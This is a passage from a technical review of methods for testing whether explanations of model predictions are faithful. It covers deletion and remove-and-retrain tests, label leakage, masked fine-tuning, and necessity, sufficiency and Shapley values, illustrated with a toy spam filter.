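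Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2-small, a small language model, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For the median component, the loss with the optimal constant was 33.0% of the loss with the mean, 17.7% of that with a value from another prompt, and 11.1% of that with zero. Most of the apparent importance under the older methods therefore came from the replacement values, not the missing information.

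The choice of replacement also affects judgments of whole circuits. Researchers had identified by hand the parts of GPT-2-small that perform this task. When Li and Janson replaced everything outside the circuit using older methods, an automated search found circuits no larger than the manual one with 84% to 85% lower loss. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss than the manual one.

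Using the optimal constant can understate the importance of a component that does the same thing on every prompt. In the task with Mary and John, a component might signal that a name comes next. Since this is true of every prompt, a constant can preserve the signal, and the component will look unimportant even if the model needs it. Finding the constant also takes computation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, starts from the mean and adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps.

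### Rankings that change with the removal method

Inflated scores would matter less if every explanation's score were inflated equally, because the ranking of methods would stay the same. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, checked this with seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the top fifth of the words as the rationale and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other examples. They then compared each rationale with 50 random sets of words of the same size. Its win rate was the share of random sets that preserved less of the original prediction than it did, so a win rate of 50% is no better than chance.

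The results for Llama 3.2 on a sentence-comparison task show how much can change:

| Ranking of words by | Win rate, rest deleted | Win rate, rest replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradients | 83.7% | 83.4% |

Words chosen by attention narrowly beat those chosen by gradients when the other words are deleted, but do worse than random words when other text replaces them. On long film reviews, however, switching from deletion to replacement raised attention's win rate on the same model from 71.3% to 91.8%. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it badly, while replacement preserves its length.

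Gaps this large were unusual. On short texts, the median difference was 1.7 points, but changing the removal method moved attention's win rate across the paper's 55% threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 cases. This happened even though the random words were removed in the same way as the rationales, so comparing with random words does not make a verdict independent of the removal method. Replacing words with fillers can be worse than deleting them. In a small test on GPT-2, attention's win rate was 59.8% with deletion but about 13% with padding or "unknown" tokens.

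Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found a similar pattern across explanation methods. For the instruction-following Gemma, the rankings agreed closely across three language models that rewrote the important words, but poorly across the other removal methods. The agreement among the rewriting models is encouraging, but all three had learned the same rewriting task and may share the same biases.

In *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, Manna and Sett (2024) used a different test, making small edits that altered a model's prediction and measuring how much the explanation changed. On film reviews, plain gradients had a higher comprehensiveness score than gradients multiplied by the input (0.36 against 0.22 for BERT). The order reversed in the new test, where plain gradients scored 0.17 and gradients multiplied by the input scored 0.66 for edits that replaced whole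 words.

This result doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar text, because the two tests measure different things. An explanation may also stay the same after an edit and still be faithful. For example, if an edit replaces "great" with "awful", the most important word stays in the same position.

### Is the response to odd text a fact about the model?

One defense of deletion is that a model's response to odd text is as real as its response to normal text. Basu and Chakraborty similarly argue that an auditor should test the model people use, not a copy retrained to handle gaps. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) holds that the right way to treat missing features depends on the application.

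The defense works when the question is about odd inputs. People do type fragments, and a model that answers the question "did" with a confidence of 0.91 has a fault its operators should know about. But the defense fails when the score is supposed to explain a prediction on normal text. Hsia and colleagues exploited the difference between fragments and full texts to greatly increase models' comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing their predictions or explanations on normal test inputs. If the same highlighted words for the same prediction can score well or badly, the score depends partly on model behavior that didn't affect the prediction.

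Still, some responses to fragments may reflect patterns a model learned from its data. Feng and colleagues took 150 remnants they had produced with one sentence-comparison model and gave them to another with a different architecture. The second model made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Accidents of separate training runs would be unlikely to produce so much agreement, so both models had probably learned similar shortcuts from the data. One of the paper's remnants is the single word "dancing", which was enough for the first model to predict a contradiction. The model may also associate that word with contradiction when it reads complete sentences. Testing models trained from several random seeds would help distinguish such learned associations from accidents of a single training run.

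## Does training on reduced inputs repair the test?

If a model responds oddly to shortened inputs because it wasn't trained on any, the obvious remedy is to train a model on them. Hase and colleagues did this by removing random words. An earlier method, designed for images, removes the parts that an explanation ranks highest and trains a new model on what remains.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call this method ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has five steps:

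1. Train a model, and use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Choose a fraction *t* and replace the top-ranked fraction *t* of each image's pixels with the average color.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat with other values of *t*, and compare the results with those for a random ranking.

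The more the accuracy falls, the better the explanation method scores.

The case for retraining is strong. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut the original model's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new model trained on such images reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still held enough information to classify most of the images, and most of the original model's drop in accuracy came from the images' unfamiliar look.

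Retraining also changed the results for popular explanation methods. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after removing the top-ranked 90% of pixels, averaged over five training runs.

| Ranking of pixels by | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Plain gradients | 66.8% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Random order | 63.5% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% |
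| VarGrad | 10.4% |

The edge detector ignores the model and marks sharp changes in brightness. Guided backpropagation is a variant of plain gradients that discards negative signals. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of an image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of those gradients and VarGrad takes their variance. The three basic methods had seemed to work without retraining, but after retraining they did worse than random order at almost every level of removal on all three image collections.

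Hooker and colleagues conclude that the basic methods are no better than guessing. But these methods did worse than random order, and a ranking with no information should match it. Something else must be keeping the retrained models' accuracy high.

### What retraining changes

The retrained model is different from the one the explanation was about. ROAR measures whether the reduced data still contain enough information to predict the label, not whether the original model used the removed inputs. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs very likely informed the original model.

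The opposite inference fails when features duplicate each other. Suppose a dataset has two features, A and B, which always equal each other and the label, and half the labels are 0 and half are 1. The original model happens to read only A. Replacing a feature with a constant gives these accuracies:

| Removed | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 100% |
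| A and B | 50% | 50% |

Suppose features A and B predict the label equally well, but the model uses only A. An explanation that names A is right and one that names B is wrong, but ROAR gives them the same score, because a model retrained without one feature can use the other. Testing the original model without retraining distinguishes the two explanations, because its output depends only on A.

Hooker and colleagues' own check on artificial data shows the same change of question. They generated 16 features for each example:

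*x*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*z*/10 + *d*ᵢ*η* + *ε*ᵢ/10

The label is 1 if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. All 16 features contain the shared noise *η*, but only the first four contain *z*, because *a*ᵢ is zero for the rest. Hooker and colleagues then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. The original linear model lost accuracy quickly. Retrained models lost none until all 12 were gone, which Hooker and colleagues count as a success for ROAR.

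But the original model uses those 12 features to cancel noise. The noise *η* is typically about ten times as large as the signal, and a linear model can estimate it from the uninformative features and subtract it from the others. Removing the 12 features breaks this subtraction, so the original model's loss of accuracy in the test without retraining reflects a real dependence on them. A retrained model can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with each other. ROAR is still correct that the 12 features carry no information about the label.

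Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, found a similar contrast on real data. They ranked features with integrated gradients and with Kernel SHAP, which estimates a feature's average contribution across many combinations of the other features. One of their models estimated a physical quantity from measurements of particle collisions. When they switched features in ranked order without retraining, both methods scored above 18 on a measure where random order scored −0.4. With retraining, the error rose almost linearly as they removed more features, as it would if the top-ranked features mattered no more than the rest. They suggest that either the rankings were poor or the remaining features could replace the missing ones. The high scores without retraining favor the second explanation.

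### Ranking again after each round

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text and changed it to handle redundant words. Suppose a review contains both "great" and "liked", and the original model relies on "great". ROAR masks "great", and the retrained model then relies on "liked", which the original ranking may have put near the bottom. Their version, Recursive ROAR, ranks the words again for each retrained model. If the explanation method is faithful, "liked" moves to the top of the new ranking, and Recursive ROAR masks it in the next round.

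When Madsen and colleagues ranked the 16 artificial features by a linear model's weights, the recursive version of ROAR matched the ideal order of removal, but the ordinary version did not. In real health records, which averaged more than 2,000 words and repeated the same facts many times, gradient explanations beat random masking only in the recursive version.

To compare methods, they plot performance against the share of masked words and compute

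score = area between the random curve and the explanation's curve ÷ area between the random curve and performance with every word masked

A score of 100% would mean the first round of masking destroyed everything the model could learn from the words, and a score of zero or less means the explanation did no better than random masking. No explanation method was consistently best. For RoBERTa, integrated gradients had the highest score on film reviews (35.1%) and sentence comparison (56.7%), but the lowest on all three artificial question-answering tasks, where it scored as low as −27.9%.

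Recursive ROAR does not remove every duplicate, because each round masks 10% of the words at once. On one of the artificial tasks, masking about 30 words in a single round left RoBERTa's performance at 65%, while masking 10 words one at a time reduced it to 30%. Masking one word per round for a whole text would take too many training runs.

The recursive version also moves further from the original model, because in later rounds the explanation method ranks words for models trained only for the test. Madsen and colleagues accept that the result describes an architecture trained on a task rather than a particular trained model.

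### Labels that leak through the gaps

A retrained model can also learn from the pattern of missing parts. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a gap on the same side. The retrained model can use the gap's position to classify the image, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

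Rong and colleagues measured how much real masks reveal by training a classifier on the masks alone, without any of the images' colors. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images. Random masks reveal nothing about the class, so leakage probably explains at least part of why the basic methods did worse than random order in Hooker and colleagues' experiments.

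The leak has an exact form in information theory. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask and *x*′ the altered image, and let *I*(*C*; *x*′) be the amount of information that the altered image contains about the class. Then

*I*(*C*; *x*′) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained model can be. The test is supposed to measure *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*), the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. *I*(*C*; *M*) is the information in the mask, and *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′) is the information the mask adds once the altered image is known. If every gap has the same color, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the last term is zero and all of *I*(*C*; *M*) inflates the accuracy.

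To make the gaps hard to see, Rong and colleagues replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors plus a little noise, a method they call ROAD, for "remove and debias". The four direct neighbors have a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal neighbors have a weight of 1/12 each.

One experiment removed pixels in two orders. If an explanation is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the pixels it ranks as most important are removed first, and slowly when the least important are removed first, so both orders should rank explanation methods alike. When the gaps were filled with a fixed color and the model was retrained, the two rankings of eight methods had a correlation of −0.01. With ROAD's blended gaps, the correlation was 0.61.

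Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage may cause much of the earlier disagreement, though some remains even when the gaps are blended in. Leakage can keep accuracy high whether the top-ranked pixels are removed or kept, which hurts a method's score in the first case and helps it in the second. Hooker and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Integrated gradients did worse than a random ranking when they removed its top-ranked pixels, but when they kept only its top 10% and retrained, accuracy was 70.4%, well above the 63.6% for random pixels.

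With blended gaps, retraining also made little difference. The rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 in the two removal orders, so ROAD skips retraining and tests the original model. Evaluating one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR. Blending works for images because neighboring pixels resemble each other, but text needs another solution because neighboring words do not.

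The same leak occurs in text. In benchmarks, explanation methods usually explain the correct label. If "bad" is evidence for a negative review, the test masks it in negative reviews but may leave it visible in positive ones, perhaps in the phrase "not bad". A retrained model can then learn that a visible "bad" means the review is positive. In one of Madsen and colleagues' artificial tasks, RoBERTa's performance rose slightly at 60% masking, even though masking more words can only remove information from the text. They argue that leakage can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but never more. This applies to tests that remove the top-ranked parts, but in tests that keep only those parts, a leak makes an explanation look better.

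*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the choice of pixels can itself reveal the label, even when only one pixel is kept. The explanation method L2X trains two models together, one to select pixels and one to predict the label from those pixels alone. On images of handwritten digits, L2X selected a single pixel per image and still classified 96.0% correctly, because the selecting model identified the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position. A model retrained on these one-pixel images could learn the same code.

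Their remedy, EVAL-X, trains one separate model to judge every explanation. During training, each pixel stays visible with a probability of 50%, regardless of what the image shows, so the model can't learn to read the label from the pattern of hidden pixels. If training succeeds completely, the model outputs the true probability of each label given the visible pixels. With L2X's selections, EVAL-X's accuracy was 11.4%, barely above guessing among ten digits. Jethani and colleagues also built an explanation method on the same idea, and its accuracy fell much less, from 93.8% to 86.7%.

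EVAL-X is less reliable for very short and very long rationales. The digit images have 784 pixels, and if each pixel is kept with a probability of 50%, almost every training image keeps between 350 and 434 of them. EVAL-X is therefore no better trained on images with one visible pixel than an ordinary model is. The low score for L2X is surely right, since no single pixel identifies a digit, but a short rationale could also score low because EVAL-X wasn't trained on such inputs. And because EVAL-X is trained on the labels, its accuracy measures how well the selected pixels predict the label, regardless of how the original model used them.

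### Better scores with less information

A newer criticism starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. It states that altering a message without access to its source can't add information about the source. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, apply it to importance maps, which give each pixel a score. Let *X* be the image, *A* the map and *Z* everything about the model and the explanation method that could affect the map. If *k* is any processing that uses only the map, then

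*I*(*Z*; *k*(*A*) | *X*) ≤ *I*(*Z*; *A* | *X*)

Blurring a map can't make it more informative about the model. If blurring still improves the ROAR score, a better score isn't by itself evidence of a more informative map.

The proof that this can happen uses two features, each set by a fair coin toss. The label equals the first feature. An importance map points to one feature or the other, depending on *Z*, and ROAR removes that feature. The first feature survives half the time, so a retrained model can be right 75% of the time. If every map instead points to the first feature, accuracy falls to 50%, the best possible ROAR score, even though this map is the same whatever the model does. If a badly trained model relied on the second feature, an accurate explanation would point to that feature and score worse.

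The experiments used three image collections, nine importance maps and three levels of removal, which gives 81 comparisons for each kind of processing. Lower accuracy means a better score.

| Test | Score improved by taking local maxima | Score improved by Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

These counts are weaker evidence than they look. Many of the differences are small, and the theorem concerns the total information in a map, not how well the map ranks pixels. Blurring a map adds no information, but it might still improve the ranking, just as smoothing a grainy photograph can make the scene easier to recognize.

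Comparing two random masks avoids this problem, because neither contains any information about the model. Song and colleagues removed 90% of each bird photograph in a collection, either as scattered pixels or as a single rectangle. After retraining, accuracy was 62.0% with scattered pixels removed and 5.3% with a rectangle removed. A model can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbors, but a rectangle can remove the whole bird.

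This casts doubt on ROAR's most striking positive result, the large advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. The random baseline also removed scattered pixels, so some of the two methods' advantage may come from the shape of their masks. Comparing them with a random baseline that removes equally compact regions would show how much. Song and colleagues studied only images, but the same precaution applies to text.

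### Subtracting a pattern instead of removing pixels

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) object to removing features one at a time. Suppose two examples from different classes differ by 1 in the first feature, by 2 in the second and hardly at all in the third. One explanation gives the features scores of 1, 2 and 0, which match the differences. Another gives them 2, 1 and 0. A retrained model can separate the examples until both of the first two features have been removed, so ROAR can't distinguish the explanations.

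GOAR uses the scores themselves, not just their order:

1. Compute a vector of importance scores for each input.
2. Subtract a multiple of this vector from the input.
3. Add a little noise, and use a diffusion model (a model that turns noisy data into realistic data) to make the result look like a normal input.
4. Retrain, and count the inputs that the model has misclassified at any strength of subtraction so far.

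The count is cumulative because a large enough subtraction can make the classes distinguishable again.

In a test with two artificial classes in 64 dimensions, Park and colleagues mixed the correct direction with increasing amounts of noise. GOAR's scores worsened as the noise grew, while ROAR's and ROAD's stayed the same. The researchers then used logistic regression models, whose weights show exactly how much each feature counts. On income data, GOAR's scores correlated at 0.97 with how well each explanation's top features matched the model's, compared with −0.75 for ROAR and −0.48 for EVAL-X.

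This comparison may favor GOAR, because the output of a logistic regression changes fastest along the direction of its weights, so subtracting a vector rewards explanations that resemble those weights. GOAR also depends on the diffusion model in step 3. Without it, every explanation method scored worse than random vectors, because the subtraction also leaked information by leaving patterns that the retrained models could learn.

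Park and colleagues accept that removing individual pixels is reasonable when the goal is to rank individual pixels. Rationales in text usually have a similar goal, which is to identify the words that matter. GOAR's experiments cover images and tables of numbers. A word can't be reduced by 30%, though it may be possible to subtract from the vector that represents it.

### Training once for every test

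Retraining for every ranking takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five models on each, or 2,700 in total. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar avoid this in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) by training a single model that can handle any number of masked words. They leave half the texts in each training batch complete. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the words at random. The model therefore trains on both almost fully masked and almost complete texts, which avoids the weakness of EVAL-X's fixed 50% masking rate. Because the masks are random, they carry no information about the label.

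The faithfulness test then works like recursive ROAR without the retraining. It masks the top-ranked words, ranks the remaining words again, and repeats until every word is masked.

To check that masked texts had become ordinary inputs, the researchers first masked every word. This left only the length of the text, so a sensible model should do at least as well as one that always guesses the most common label. RoBERTa did worse than this baseline after ordinary fine-tuning but reached it after masked fine-tuning.

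They also used a statistical test to measure how unusual the model's internal values are for texts masked according to an explanation, compared with randomly masked texts. This matters because an explanation might mask all the adjectives, for example, which random masking almost never does. At the usual 5% threshold, the masked texts passed consistently only after masked fine-tuning. Passing doesn't prove that the inputs are ordinary, since the test may miss some differences. The test also flagged fully masked texts in a few datasets, which the researchers attribute to such texts being rare in the comparison data.

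Training on reduced inputs did not lower performance on complete texts for any of the 16 datasets, but it needed about twice as many passes through the data. On two artificial tasks, the larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly, in the worst case in three of five runs.

On sentences from film reviews, the average gap between random masking and masking by plain gradients was 12.2 points. With leave-one-out scoring, the gap was 51.6 points, but it fell to 16.6 when the scoring ignored the sign of each word's effect, as gradients do here. Much of the lead therefore comes from using the sign to mask only words that support the correct label, which can push the model toward the opposite label. Leave-one-out scoring also has an advantage because it ranks words by masking them, the same operation that the test uses.

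The main objection is that the fine-tuned model is not the one that people wanted to explain. The researchers answer that people should deploy the fine-tuned model, so that the tested and deployed models are the same. That is a good answer for a new classifier but not for one already in use. A fine-tuned copy may be as accurate as the original and still rely on different words, because training on inputs with gaps rewards a model for learning clues it can use when others are missing. Feng and colleagues' extra training on fragments had a similar effect.

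The approach also depends on models that learned to fill in masked words before fine-tuning, as RoBERTa did. For models that predict the next word, Madsen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adding mask tokens to the training text or telling the model that some of the content is redacted.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) describes another method that fine-tunes once, with random masks that do not depend on the explanation. To check it, the researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to an explanation method's output, so that they knew the correct ranking in advance. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than existing tests did. The check shows that the score responds to noise, but it assumes that the original explanation was faithful.

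*F-Fidelity* also shows that we can infer from the score how many features matter. For a faithful explanation, the score stays level as the mask grows, then changes and levels off again. The lengths of the level stretches depend on the size of the true explanation.

The table compares the methods with plain deletion.

| Method | Model tested | Cost | Remaining artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion without retraining | Original | Running the model | Unfamiliar inputs |
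| ROAR | New model for each ranking and fraction | Many full training runs | Duplicates hide dependence, gaps leak labels, compact gaps score better |
| Recursive ROAR | Series of new models | Many training runs, new rankings each round | Label leaks, some duplicates |
| ROAD | Original | Under 1% of ROAR's computing time | Compact gaps score better, blending suits only images |
| EVAL-X | Separate judging model | One training run | Very short and very long rationales are unfamiliar |
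| GOAR | New models for shifted inputs | Retraining plus a diffusion model | Patterns that the diffusion model fails to remove |
| Faithfulness measurable model | Fine-tuned model, ideally the deployed one | About twice the usual fine-tuning | May rely on different words from an ordinary model |
| F-Fidelity | Fine-tuned copy | One round of fine-tuning | Copy may rely on different features from the original |

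## What if parts are redundant or only work together?

Even if removing a unit had no side effects, testing units one at a time could give the wrong answer. Suppose a spam filter receives the message "You're a winner! Claim your prize at this link." The filter labels a message as spam if it contains a link and at least one of the words "winner" and "prize".

Deleting either "winner" or "prize" alone leaves the label unchanged, because the other word and the link are still there. Deleting the link alone removes the label. Leave-one-out scoring therefore gives "winner" and "prize" the same score as "your", although deleting both of them would remove the label. Keeping one unit at a time is no better, since all three score zero because none is enough alone to produce the label.

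"Winner" and "prize" are redundant, since either can substitute for the other. The link interacts with them, since it has an effect only when at least one of them is present. Both problems occur in practice. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of AI agents in which every agent has a clone. When any one agent is removed, its clone still does the work, so leave-one-out scores fall sharply. A description of an activation can likewise state the same thing in two claims. *TracLLM* (2025) gives an example in which two passages support the answer "Alice is taller than Charlie" only together, so a test that supplies one passage at a time would find neither important.

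### Outcomes with more causes than they need

An outcome is overdetermined if several causes were each enough to produce it. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) discuss two arsonists who drop lit matches in a dry forest, where either match alone would burn down the forest. Under the usual legal test, something is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Neither match passes, because the other would have burned down the forest anyway.

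Halpern and Pearl solve this by testing for dependence under changed circumstances, provided the change doesn't interfere with the process that led to the outcome. If the second arsonist hadn't dropped a match, the fire would have depended on the first match, so the first match is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the second. In the spam message, the label depends on "winner" once "prize" is removed, so "winner" is a cause too.

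*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows the test to hold other factors at their actual values but not to change them. Under this rule, the two matches together are one cause, and each match is only part of it. In the spam message, the link is a cause by itself, while "winner" and "prize" are a cause only as a pair. The newer definition has the advantage of distinguishing fires that needed both matches from fires that needed only one.

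Sometimes either of two causes would have been enough to produce an effect, but only one did. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) calls this pattern preemption and treats it separately from overdetermination.

Deleting words can't distinguish the two patterns. One spam filter might always search for both words, while another stops searching as soon as it finds "winner". Both give the same label whichever words are deleted, but the second filter never searches for "prize" in the original message. Halpern separates such cases by adding variables for the intermediate steps, such as whether each rock hits the bottle. For a model, that means examining its internal states as well as its inputs and outputs.

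### Minimal sets

A set of units is minimal sufficient if keeping only that set preserves the outcome and keeping only part of it does not. The spam message has two such sets, {A, C} and {B, C}. A set is minimal necessary if removing it destroys the outcome and removing only part of it does not. The message also has two of these, {C} and {A, B}.

Either list can be worked out from the other. To remove the label, a deletion has to break every sufficient set, so it must include at least one unit from each. C belongs to both {A, C} and {B, C}, so deleting C is enough. If C is kept, both A and B have to be deleted. Conversely, a sufficient set must contain at least one unit from every minimal necessary set, which means C plus either A or B.

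Researchers in formal explainability, who use logic to prove statements about models, compute similar sets. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the prediction while the rest stay fixed. In a small example from *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the only abductive explanation contains two features, and each of them alone is a contrastive explanation. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one. Both kinds of explanation therefore identify the same load-bearing units overall. For the spam message, these are A, B and C,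 but not "your".

A guarantee for all values is stricter than passing a deletion test, and the difference matters in real models. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, trained a classifier on film reviews and tried every combination of replaced words in short sentences. The classifier labeled "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. It gave the same label when a filler replaced every word except "choose", or every word except "even". But replacing just one word of the full sentence made the prediction positive if that word was "choose", "even", "better" or "paul". When "even" was replaced, for example, the remaining words canceled the effect of "choose", so "choose" doesn't guarantee the label and isn't an abductive explanation. Because adding words can cancel a label, minimal sets from simple deletion tests may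 not match up as neatly as they do for the spam filter.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Necessity and sufficiency can also be matters of degree. Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, defines them for a possible cause *x* and an outcome *y*:

probability of necessity = *P*(*y* would not have occurred without *x*, given that *x* and *y* both occurred)

probability of sufficiency = *P*(*y* would have occurred with *x*, given that neither occurred)

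In one of Pearl's examples, two riflemen who never miss shoot a prisoner on their captain's order. Each shot has a probability of necessity of 0, because the other shot would have killed the prisoner, and a probability of sufficiency of 1.

The two probabilities can also differ in the other direction. Pearl uses data on leukemia among children in Utah after nuclear tests in Nevada. Leukemia killed 30 of 69,160 children with high exposure to fallout and 16 of 59,026 with low exposure. If exposure never protected anyone and the groups were otherwise comparable, the probability of necessity is 0.375, meaning that more than a third of the highly exposed children who died would have survived without the high exposure. Under the same assumptions, the probability of sufficiency is 0.00016, so high exposure would have killed almost none of the children who survived with low exposure.

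Pearl needs these assumptions because nobody can observe the same child with both high and low exposure. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) calculate the ranges that remain possible without the assumptions. Researchers who study a model don't have this problem, because they can run the model on the same input with and without a unit. But they still have to choose which inputs to average over.

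Watson and colleagues use simpler definitions. Their probability of sufficiency is the share of cases with the unit that also have the outcome, and their probability of necessity is the share of cases with the outcome that also have the unit. The table shows both versions for the spam filter, assuming that the eight possible combinations of A, B and C are equally common.

| | Necessity, Pearl | Sufficiency, Pearl | Necessity, Watson | Sufficiency, Watson |
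|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Winner" or "prize" | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Link | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |

The filter labels {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C} as spam. Two of these three combinations contain A, so Watson's necessity for "winner" is 2/3. Deleting A removes the label from {A, C} but not from {A, B, C}, so Pearl's necessity is 1/2. It would be 0 for the original message alone, which contains all three units. Averaging over other messages shows that "winner" matters, but the result no longer describes the original message.

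Watson and colleagues also apply their measures to sets. {A, C} has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 2/3, because it misses spam that contains only B and C. Listing {B, C} as an alternative raises the combined necessity to 1, because every spam email contains at least one of the two sets. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also argues for combining the two criteria, because searching for only one can miss important features.

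### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To apply them to a model, researchers start with no units and add them one at a time, recording how much each changes the output. A unit's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

Shapley value of *i* = average of [output with *i* and the units before it − output with only the units before it]

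Let the spam filter's output be 1 for spam and 0 otherwise. In each order, exactly one unit changes the label to spam.

| Order | Unit that changes the label |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

The Shapley values are therefore 1/6 for "winner", 1/6 for "prize" and 2/3 for the link. They add up to 1, the total change in the output, and they give "winner" and "prize" credit that leave-one-out scoring missed.

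But a filter that labels a message as spam if it contains a link, or if it contains both "winner" and "prize", would have the same values: 1/6 for each word and 2/3 for the link. In this filter the link is sufficient but not necessary, so deleting it doesn't change the label. You therefore can't tell from a Shapley value of 2/3 whether deleting the link would change the label.

Watson and colleagues show that a unit's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding the unit to a random set increases the set's sufficiency. It is also the average drop in the output when the unit is removed, if units are removed one at a time in random order. The value therefore mixes sufficiency with necessity.

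Redundancy also divides the credit. If the message contained nine interchangeable words that served the same purpose as "winner" and "prize", each would have a value of only 1/90 and the link's value would rise to 9/10, even though the message would still need one of those words as much as before. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) reports this effect in malware detectors. After the researchers gave each feature an exact copy, roughly half of the credit moved from the originals to the copies in one type of model. In another type, some groups of features lost more than 80% of their credit and others lost little.

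*MinShap* (2026) criticizes Shapley values for nearly the opposite reason, that a feature can have a positive value even when the other features make it redundant. This is a problem when deciding which features a model can do without, but a score of zero for "winner" would be a more misleading explanation of the spam label than 1/6.

The table compares the summaries for the original message.

| Summary | Result | What it leaves out |
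|---|---|---|
| Deleting one unit at a time | A: 0, B: 0, C: 1 | The label needs A or B |
| Keeping one unit at a time | A: 0, B: 0, C: 0 | Every unit's role |
| One minimal sufficient set | {A, C} | B can replace A, but nothing can replace C |
| All minimal sufficient sets | {A, C}, {B, C} | How much each unit changes the model's confidence |
| All minimal necessary sets | {C}, {A, B} | How much each unit changes the model's confidence |
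| Shapley values | A: 1/6, B: 1/6, C: 2/3 | Which units work together, and whether any is necessary or sufficient |

### The cost of testing combinations

A text with *n* units has 2ⁿ subsets, because each unit can be present or absent. Ten words have 1,024 subsets, 20 have about a million, and 100 have more than 10³⁰. Watson and colleagues limited their tests on film reviews to sentences of at most ten words. But a complete search can guarantee its results. On 100 loan applications, they required a sufficiency of at least 0.9. All of their method's explanations met this threshold, compared with 86% of those from Anchors.

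Formal methods also become slow. Deriving the smallest sufficient set from the contrastive explanations is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case, although *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can often do it in practice. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) finds that computing an abductive explanation takes more solver calls than computing a contrastive one.

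Researchers can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders, but the sample may miss rare combinations. "Winner" changes the label in one order out of six, so ten random orders have a 16% chance of giving it a score of zero. With nine interchangeable words, 100 random orders would give any particular one a score of zero about a third of the time.

*llmSHAP* (2025) describes a version that needs less computation because it calculates Shapley values only within small windows of neighboring units and then averages them. This can miss units that work together but are too far apart to share a window. If the spam message consists only of A, B and C in that order and each window covers two units, "winner" and the link never share a window. "Winner" then scores 0 and "prize" scores 1/4, although the filter treats the two words identically.

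**Greedy search.** A greedy search makes the best choice at each step without checking whether another choice would work out better later. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, use one to find sufficient sets:

1. Mask the unit whose removal lowers the output least, and repeat until every unit is masked.
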